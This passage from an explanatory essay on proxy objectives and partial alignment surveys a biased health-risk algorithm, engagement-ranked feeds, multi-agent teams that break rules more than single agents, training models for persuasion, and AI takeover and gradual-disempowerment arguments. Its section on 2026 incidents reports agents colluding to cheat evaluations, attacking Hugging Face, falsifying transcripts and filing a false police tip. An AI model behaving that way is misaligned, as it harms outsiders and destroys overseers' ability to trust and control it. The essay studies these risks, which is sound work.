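| Condition | Favours graded loss | Favours collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the scores | Small for every plan the system can reach | Small on average but huge for a few plans |
| Omissions | People can make up for what is missing | Nothing else can replace what is missing |
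| Floors | Something stops the system from taking more | The system can keep taking, or can remove the floor |
| Size of the rarest errors | Light-tailed | Heavy-tailed |
| Amount of optimisation | The search is limited or stops in time | The search continues to the extreme |

One condition on the right can be enough to cause large losses. For example, a system with light-tailed errors may still drive an omitted attribute to its minimum. One condition on the left can make up for the absence of another. An objective with one terrible error is fairly safe in a system that draws only 30 plans, and an incomplete objective does limited damage if the floors are high.

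Present-day reward models mostly seem to belong on the left. Their measured errors are consistent with light tails, their losses grow smoothly, and developers can stop training. This supports Carlsmith and Grace for today's assistants, but it is weaker evidence about much more capable systems, because capability can move a system to the right without any change in its objective. A better planner finds more of the plans that its objective scores incorrectly, and it may also be able to remove floors. The video service's viewer can delete the app, which limits how much sleep she loses to it. If the service could stop her from deleting it, that limit would be gone, even though the objective would still be viewing time.

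## Systems that met their targets and harmed people

Hospitals and social media companies, like developers of language models, give their systems measurable objectives. Some of these systems have performed well on those objectives while harming people in ways that nobody was measuring.

### Predicting costs instead of needs

Many American health systems offer programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, they applied such tools to roughly 200 million people a year around 2019. One of the most widely used algorithms scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were accurate, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues,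 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's programme automatically selected anyone whose risk score was above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

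| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm appeared to treat both groups alike when its scores were compared with the following year's bills. Only the last row, on health, shows the problem.

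Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Every patient in the study had insurance, but insured patients can still lack transport to a clinic or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and to Black patients' lower trust in the health care system. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs didn't help, because the developers had trained it to predict spending, which was already unequal.

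The people harmed were the Black patients who missed a place. To estimate how many places were at stake, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly swapped a White patient above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 such places, 288 would go to Black patients instead of White patients. Real software would probably move fewer, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance.

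The study doesn't measure how much health these patients lost by missing a place, but it does show that Black patients had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Based on other medical research, differences that large imply gaps in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. These figures describe how much sicker the Black patients were, and so how much they stood to gain from extra care, rather than how many died for lack of it.

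Doctors had a say in most enrolments and could have compensated for the scores, but they barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients predicted to have the most illnesses would have given 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues looked for a fix by training three new algorithms on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

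| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness rather than spending nearly doubles the Black share of the group selected. The selected patients account for more of the illness but less of the spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. Part of the gap therefore came from a poor proxy, which better engineering can fix, and part came from a real difference between what the health system wanted and what was good for patients.

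The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer had the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

This case roughly fits the view that alignment can tolerate errors, because people noticed that the objective was wrong and removed most of the bias by changing it, without building a new system. But finding the problem took outside researchers with rare access to the algorithm's inputs, its objective and the patients' later health. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. An algorithm could do well on that test even if it matched places to patients' needs badly.

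### Engagement and what people say they want

Most social media feeds have an objective close to that of the invented video service. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed, so the ranking met its objective.

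In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 American users what they thought of the result. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary.

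| Question | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| How angry is the author? | +0.47 |
| How angry does the tweet make you? | +0.27 |
| How happy does the tweet make you? | +0.12 |
| How do you feel about the other political side after reading it? | −0.17 (worse) |
| Do you want to see tweets like this? (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Do you want to see tweets like this? (political tweets) | −0.18 |

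These differences are modest. If the answers followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For a gap of 0.18, the figure is about 55%.

Users liked the ranked feed's tweets very slightly more overall than the latest tweets, and the ranked feed made them happier as well as angrier. But the political tweets it chose suited them less than the latest political tweets did. For political tweets, the ranking served the preferences people reveal through their behaviour at the expense of those they state when asked.

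Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, so such a feed might please its reader without helping the people being attacked. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one greatly reduced the attacks without showing people more of their own side. Both versions could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better.

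### Changing the feed

People's reactions to single tweets don't show whether a feed has a longer-lasting effect on how they feel. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering the feeds of 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered posts as they arrived, so the researchers didn't need X's permission. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence.

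The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved the hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds. An earlier version of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the results in detail. All the scales in this table run from 0 to 100.

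| Change to the feed | Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | Anger while scrolling | Sadness while scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 | +5.1 | +4.4 |

Americans' feelings towards the other party have been cooling by less than one point a year, so the two-point change from a week of reranking equals about three years of that trend. The estimates are rough, and the true gain in warmth from seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and Beckwith's news summary of the study, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasts.

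Neither change had a significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they reposted or liked what they saw. If this holds up, X could remove some of the harm with little effect on its objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, once a robot has finished optimising, any improvement in what it neglected would reduce its reward. X's feed seems to have been well short of that point. Rates of reposting and liking did tend to be higher when people saw more hostility, though, and Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might find a small effect.

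The experiment changed the amount of one kind of post, so it didn't measure how X's own ranking affects people compared with no ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, but their hostility towards the other party and their well-being didn't change significantly.

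People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions by about 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and news questions. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched in the other direction showed no matching change. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the accounts people follow. The ranking led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the ranking was turned off.

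The change of opinion was a side effect of optimizing for engagement, and switching the system off didn't reverse it. This is evidence against the assumption that people can undo a feed's effects at any time by changing its objective. A change of opinion isn't a harm in itself, and people will disagree about whether this one was for the better.

The two experiments on X are compatible, even though only one found an effect on hostility. Piccardi and colleagues isolated hostile posts and studied people in the months before an election. Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds, which differed in many other ways, in a year without a presidential election. The two experiments and the audit of Twitter suggest that engagement ranking has modest effects on each user, but none of them supports the stronger claim that it makes users miserable.

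### Teams of agents and single agents

Feeds and risk scores have simple objectives that they can't evaluate. A language model trained to follow ethical rules can recognize that a task would hurt someone and refuse it or do it differently. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, for some models, a team was less careful than a single model, even though its members could check each other's work. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments use its model Claude Opus 4.1.

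The researchers wrote 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with the rules, and gave each one both to a single agent and to a team of agents built from the same model. In ten of the tasks, the AI plays a consultancy that writes a proposal for a client. Each of these ten tasks is based on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. One client is a bank that wants more profit from its loans. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal by charging minority borrowers more, and paid a $335 million settlement for doing so. The other two tasks involve writing software.

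The consultancy teams have managers, specialists and interns who email one another, and one agent who writes the final proposal. For a fair comparison, the single agent was given a list of the same roles and told to imagine a discussion between them. AI graders then gave every proposal two scores from 1 to 7. The business score was based on criteria for consulting competitions. The other score measured adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, in areas such as discrimination, privacy and personal safety. Shen and colleagues don't claim that this second score measures ethics in general.

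The teams did better than single agents on business goals but much worse on adherence. Over the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher on adherence, partly because they refused more often. A refusal earns nearly full marks for adherence because it proposes nothing harmful. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

In one run of the bank task, the single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial education and clearer fees instead. It scored 7 for adherence and 2 for business. A team proposed seeking out customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, offering them loans designed for repeated refinancing, and keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. That proposal scored 2.5 for adherence and 5.5 for business.

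AI graders might favor proposals for their cautious language, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know which system had written each proposal, and they were told to ignore its tone and judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38. The AI graders had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The human ratings therefore confirm the gap, though it is somewhat smaller. The raters were not experts in ethics, and each proposal had only one rater.

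### The sepsis task

One of the software tasks has a result that can be measured without a grader's opinion. The agents had to write a program that read summaries of intensive-care patients and decided whom to treat for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly kill. The program was meant to keep both the average cost and the number of missed cases low. A quarter of the patients had sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

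The following invented policies show how the two aims conflict. Of 100 patients, 25 have sepsis, and discharging a patient carries a penalty of 1 unit.

| Policy | Average cost | Sepsis cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 8.0 | 0 |
| Treat 60 patients, 24 of them with sepsis | 5.2 | 1 |
| Treat 30 patients, 18 of them with sepsis | 3.1 | 7 |
| Treat nobody | 1.0 | 25 |

The program saves 7 units for each patient it sends away, whether healthy or dying. A better program can at first reduce the cost by finding healthy patients to discharge, but past some point it can save more money only by discharging sick ones.

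Across 50 runs of each kind, the single agents mostly settled for simple methods that missed few cases. The teams tried more methods and found most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases. When Shen and colleagues told the agents they could ignore ethics, the single agents still consistently refused to discharge patients in life-threatening ways, but the teams were more willing to.

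The other software task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The instructions also limited misinformation to 5%. In one pair of runs, a single agent's choices were 20% misinformation and drew 2.7 million views, while a team's were 88% misinformation and drew 4.1 million. The team's documentation described a system for reducing misinformation, but the ranking code, written by a different agent, put the articles most likely to be false at the top.

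Both systems broke the limit in that example, and neither reached the target of 5 million views. The team's result also looks more like a mistake than a decision to mislead readers, though the effect on readers is the same either way. Shen and colleagues agree that failures of competence can cause failures of alignment.

### Why the teams did worse

Shen and colleagues found two main causes when they read the agents' messages. The first was the division of labour. A manager splits the job into parts, and an agent that only has to project revenue or search the web has little reason to consider whom the whole plan would hurt. The ethical limits tend to disappear unless the manager writes them into each part. A single agent works on the whole problem, and in these tasks it always considered the ethics explicitly.

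The second cause was that agents with objections had little influence. In the consultancies, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents who had kept working. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work they were shown. One agent that had designed a fairly balanced way to rank the news approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and did not mention the conflict. Simple attempts to add more review did not close the gap.

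Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with strict hierarchies and others with none, and found that scores changed only slightly with structure. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight agents all scored below single agents on adherence.

The choice of model made a large difference. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's. All scales run from 0 to 1.

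| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Adherence, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Adherence, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed on the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but not on the news task. There, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1 both alone and in teams, though teams still recommended more than single agents, by as much as before.

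Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, had no clear gap, but neither result is very encouraging. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on adherence even when it worked alone, so its teams' scores had less room to drop. When Shen and colleagues graded it by OpenAI's own published specification instead of Anthropic's, teams did worse in only some of the scenarios. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format and did worse than single agents on the business tasks.

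No bank or hospital used any of these plans, so they have not harmed anyone yet. The people harmed would have been borrowers, patients and readers, none of whom is the client. The experiments support Großmann's claim that systems which behave well separately can do harm together, but they also show that this harm isn't inevitable. All five models date from 2025, and the difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 is a good reason not to assume that current models have the same gap. That difference is also a reason to test teams directly, because single-agent results would not have revealed which tasks still had the problem.

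### Training models to win

The agents in these teams received a business goal only after their training. Companies can also train a model on the goal, by rewarding whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen and Llama this way, two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

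For each item, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages, and in one version also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message. They compared the trained model with the original on items it hadn't seen, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to look for deception and other harms.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and election pairs combine results from different models or training methods, so the next table lists each gain beside the harm from the same trained model. All of its figures are for the version of the training that included the audience's thoughts. Each gain is the trained model's win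 rate against the original model minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Harm | Messages with the harm, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
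| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Harm usually rose along with success, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Qwen's disinformation on social media increased by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. This is a large relative increase from a low starting point, and about 95% of the posts still contained no disinformation.

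Success and dishonesty didn't always increase together, however, so the word "bargain" in the paper's title doesn't quite fit the results. On social media, simulated users preferred the trained Llama's posts slightly more often than the original's, but the trained model spread less disinformation, though it encouraged harmful behaviour more often. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more of them. Some of the deception therefore brought the seller no benefit, and a company might be able to remove it without losing sales.

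Simulated customers may not resemble real ones, so El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. Companies therefore seem to have a commercial incentive to train models this way. Such training would harm buyers who received something different from what they had read about, and voters and readers who believed false statements. El and Zou point out that the company that trains the model often loses nothing from this harm unless a court holds it liable.

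### Agents that went beyond their assignment

The hospital's algorithm and Twitter's ranking performed only their assigned tasks. But in two incidents in 2026, AI agents harmed or troubled outsiders by doing things outside their assignments.

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to complete because of design mistakes. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began to cooperate on ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 of them later took part in a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

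The agents' objective was a score, which was meant to show how good they were at hacking. An agent that cheats on an impossible exercise raises its score but gives the evaluators no useful information about its hacking ability. As in the other cases, the proxy diverged from what people wanted. But Hugging Face had no connection with the exercises, whereas the designers of a hospital algorithm at least had patients in mind.

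The attack was also unnecessary, even for the score, because the agents were trying to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion, and OpenAI's records became less reliable because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. For the investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and METR estimates that their analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

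The second incident did far less damage. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

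The tip ended up labelled as spam, so it apparently misled nobody. If someone had believed the false tip, it could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. Anthropic described the overall impact of the actions as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police objected most to the two months Anthropic took to detect the tip and tell them about it, a delay they called "unacceptable". Rules on reporting incidents could shorten the time between detection and disclosure, but they can't help before the company notices what its system did.

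## Outcomes between full alignment and extinction

The makers of the hospital algorithm could retrain it, and Anthropic could cut off live internet access for its evaluations. People would lose the ability to make such corrections if a partly aligned AI became powerful enough to decide what happened to them. They might also lose it slowly, by coming to depend on AI systems too essential to switch off. Extinction is one possible result, but people survive in many others, which differ in how well people would live and whether they could ever change their situation.

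### An AI that cares a little

If misaligned AIs had taken over and had no further use for people, keeping them alive would still take very few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, before any losses in growing food. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects the AIs' main loss to come from delay. Working around people would probably slow their industrial expansion by less than a month, and they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If they made no such effort, he expects the expansion to kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans.

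Superintelligent AIs would need a reason to spare Earth, even if doing so took only a tiny share of their resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give away $77 just because he can afford to. Trade might not give the AIs a reason either, since they could get more from using the sunlight themselves than from anything people made with it. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are kept because people like them.

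Yudkowsky says his analogy covers only an AI that doesn't care about people at all. In an exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that an AI might well care about them slightly. Humans are the only known highly intelligent minds, and they spend more than a millionth of their resources on creatures too weak to demand anything. A mind with many different preferences is more likely to include a little kindness, and training puts little pressure on a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for behaving well towards users.

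One reply is that human kindness came from a long list of evolutionary and cultural accidents that AIs won't share. But Christiano argues that if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and other minds will probably have some of their own. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's slight concern for people might not take a form people would want. An AI that spent a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. Or it might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, hold them to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise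 for nematodes. The AI's other preferences could also distort its concern, as with the AI that conserves an edited version of humanity. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, because they doubt an AI would pick up even this much concern.

Christiano replies that people who are trying to help other creatures will try something else if those creatures hate the result. This is a good answer to the examples of the nematodes and the unsafe wishes, because people would object to those outcomes at once. It works less well when people like every step. Soares worries that they could accept one change after another and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and alter them instead of killing them. Even if Christiano is right, people would have lost control of nearly everything.

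Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as aliens they met later, would reward them for it. He also gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay, AIs racing one another might be unable to wait, or a very minor priority might never get any attention. Together, these figures imply about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively wanted people dead, he estimates that about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He counts changing someone against their will as death if that person would consider the change as bad as dying.

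Greenblatt calls his notes very speculative, and the 70% result depends heavily on the first figure. One commenter put that figure at no more than 10–15%, which would cut the result to about 10%. The commenter argued that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably also have prevented the takeover.

An AI could care about people enough to spare them but not enough to leave them in charge. Suppose that under its objective a takeover gains it a million points, taking power from people loses it 1,000, and killing them would lose it another 1,000. Sparing them gives up only a billionth of the takeover's gain, or 0.001 points. The AI therefore scores highest by taking over and keeping everyone alive.

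Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that developers will build an AI whose other goals outweigh human control. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but agents don't always act on that understanding, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

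### Near misses

Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that making an AI slightly more aligned could do harm. An AI whose only objective is to make paperclips has no direct reason to create minds, but one whose objective is close to human values might create enormous numbers of them. If that objective were wrong about how those minds should feel, the AI could cause more suffering than the one making paperclips.

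In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of human values except for one stray minus sign, so it makes the world as bad as possible by human standards. He compares this to a mistake in Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. A colleague asked an aide whether an email that appeared to come from Google was genuine. The aide meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account, which would not have happened if the reply had been complete gibberish.

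This AI is a near miss only in its design, which one correction would fix. Its ranking of outcomes is as far from human values as possible, and it would disagree with the video service's viewer on all six pairs. The example therefore shows that a small mistake in specifying an objective can produce a very large mismatch, not that a closer match in rankings makes things worse. Tomasik hopes the case is unrealistic, and suggests that separate teams could specify the objective independently to catch such errors.

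His other example is a little more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands what a happy mind is, and the minds it builds suffer from depression or other illnesses. The AI's objective could rank most outcomes correctly. The suffering would be much less concentrated than in the first example because the AI isn't trying to cause it, but there could still be a vast amount of it.

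The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to align AI with human values, and zero if alignment succeeds completely. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

Tomasik adds a calculation for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Suppose that, by default, the future would contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI told to minimise suffering could remove only that millionth, but if the sign of its objective were reversed, it would create the maximum. The instruction therefore increases expected suffering if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. For someone who wants to create happiness, the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, because happiness is also rare by default and a reversal would destroy little of it. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on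 whether it holds once other considerations are included.

The near-miss argument holds only if the AI can carry out its objective on a vast scale, nobody can correct it, its error affects how minds feel, and it causes more suffering than an AI with an unrelated objective would. Tomasik doubts the last condition. A paperclip maximiser might simulate creatures in agony as part of some useful calculation, with nothing in its objective to prevent this, while an AI with a flawed idea of happiness might at least avoid torture. The argument therefore justifies looking for this kind of error, but it is a poor reason to prefer a less aligned AI.

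Other writers agree that the worst outcomes deserve separate attention. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that risks of suffering on this scale are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability, and that superintelligence could also help prevent them. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) suggests that avoiding a set of terrible outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific good one. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that even an AI that perfectly matched today's values could be a problem, because it could lock in their flaws.

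### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control of the future without any AI seizing it. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, Christiano warned that machine learning will help people "get what we can measure", which could cause a slow catastrophe (quoted in Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*). Police might use AI to reduce reported crime, for example, while residents became no safer. Christiano adds that training can produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and that these could come to dominate a system and make it break down suddenly.

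*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence seizes power. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

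Her main example is an invented 2040 in which fake evidence has ruined public debate, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another harder to solve. For instance, a government will struggle to retrain millions of workers if nobody believes what it says.

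Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, so the outcome depends on whether damage builds up faster than people repair it. If a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 10 in each shock and regains 8 before the next, it will collapse within fifty shocks, but it will never collapse if it regains all 10. The 2040 story shows how the harms could combine but gives no estimate of the rates of damage and repair.

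Kulveit and colleagues describe how economies, cultures and states could stop serving people well without a collapse. These systems serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because the systems depend on people's work and cooperation. AI could remove that dependence even if every AI system did exactly what its principal wanted.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If one company replaced its staff with cheaper AI systems, its rivals would have to do the same or lose business, and investors would favour firms that could grow without hiring. Students would stop preparing for jobs they expected to disappear, which would give employers another reason to automate. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified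 model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything, so early pay rises would not be good evidence that wages will stay high.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be well off but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. These invented figures illustrate the difference using only income from work.

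| | Size of the economy | Share paid to workers | Income from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

In the second row, workers earn more than they do today, but companies have much less reason to care what workers want. In the third row, workers are poor although the economy is rich, and AI companies may also have bid up the price of land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from capable AI to lost jobs and people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that society would have to manage much of this risk through how it adopts AI and provides for people.

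Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create, recommend and consume culture would weaken that limit. The video service might replace its filmmakers with a system that generates clips, tests thousands of versions and keeps the ones that hold viewers longest. People would then have less say in which videos were made, even though they would have more to watch.

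AI systems have already passed on a piece of culture in one small case. In 2023 a volatile personality called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. News stories and posts about it entered the training data for later models, and even some models from other companies can now easily slip into the same behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm has been small.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

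Using one of these systems to correct another may not be enough. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies could also use their wealth to lobby against the tax and influence voters' views of it.

### Resistance, ownership and votes

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In these accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, but Jedlička argues that real people notice and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled,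 which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, so any loss of influence might not be global.

People seem unlikely to give up so much without resisting, but their resistance might fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and AI may remove that need. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, when people have lost little and may see less reason to resist. Cautious countries would also have to withstand competition from less cautious ones. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the economies whose people had the least influence would become the most powerful.

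Institutions can also adapt in ways that are hard to undo. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks and permanently shaped the network. Early decisions about who may own an AI system, or what it may decide, could last just as long.

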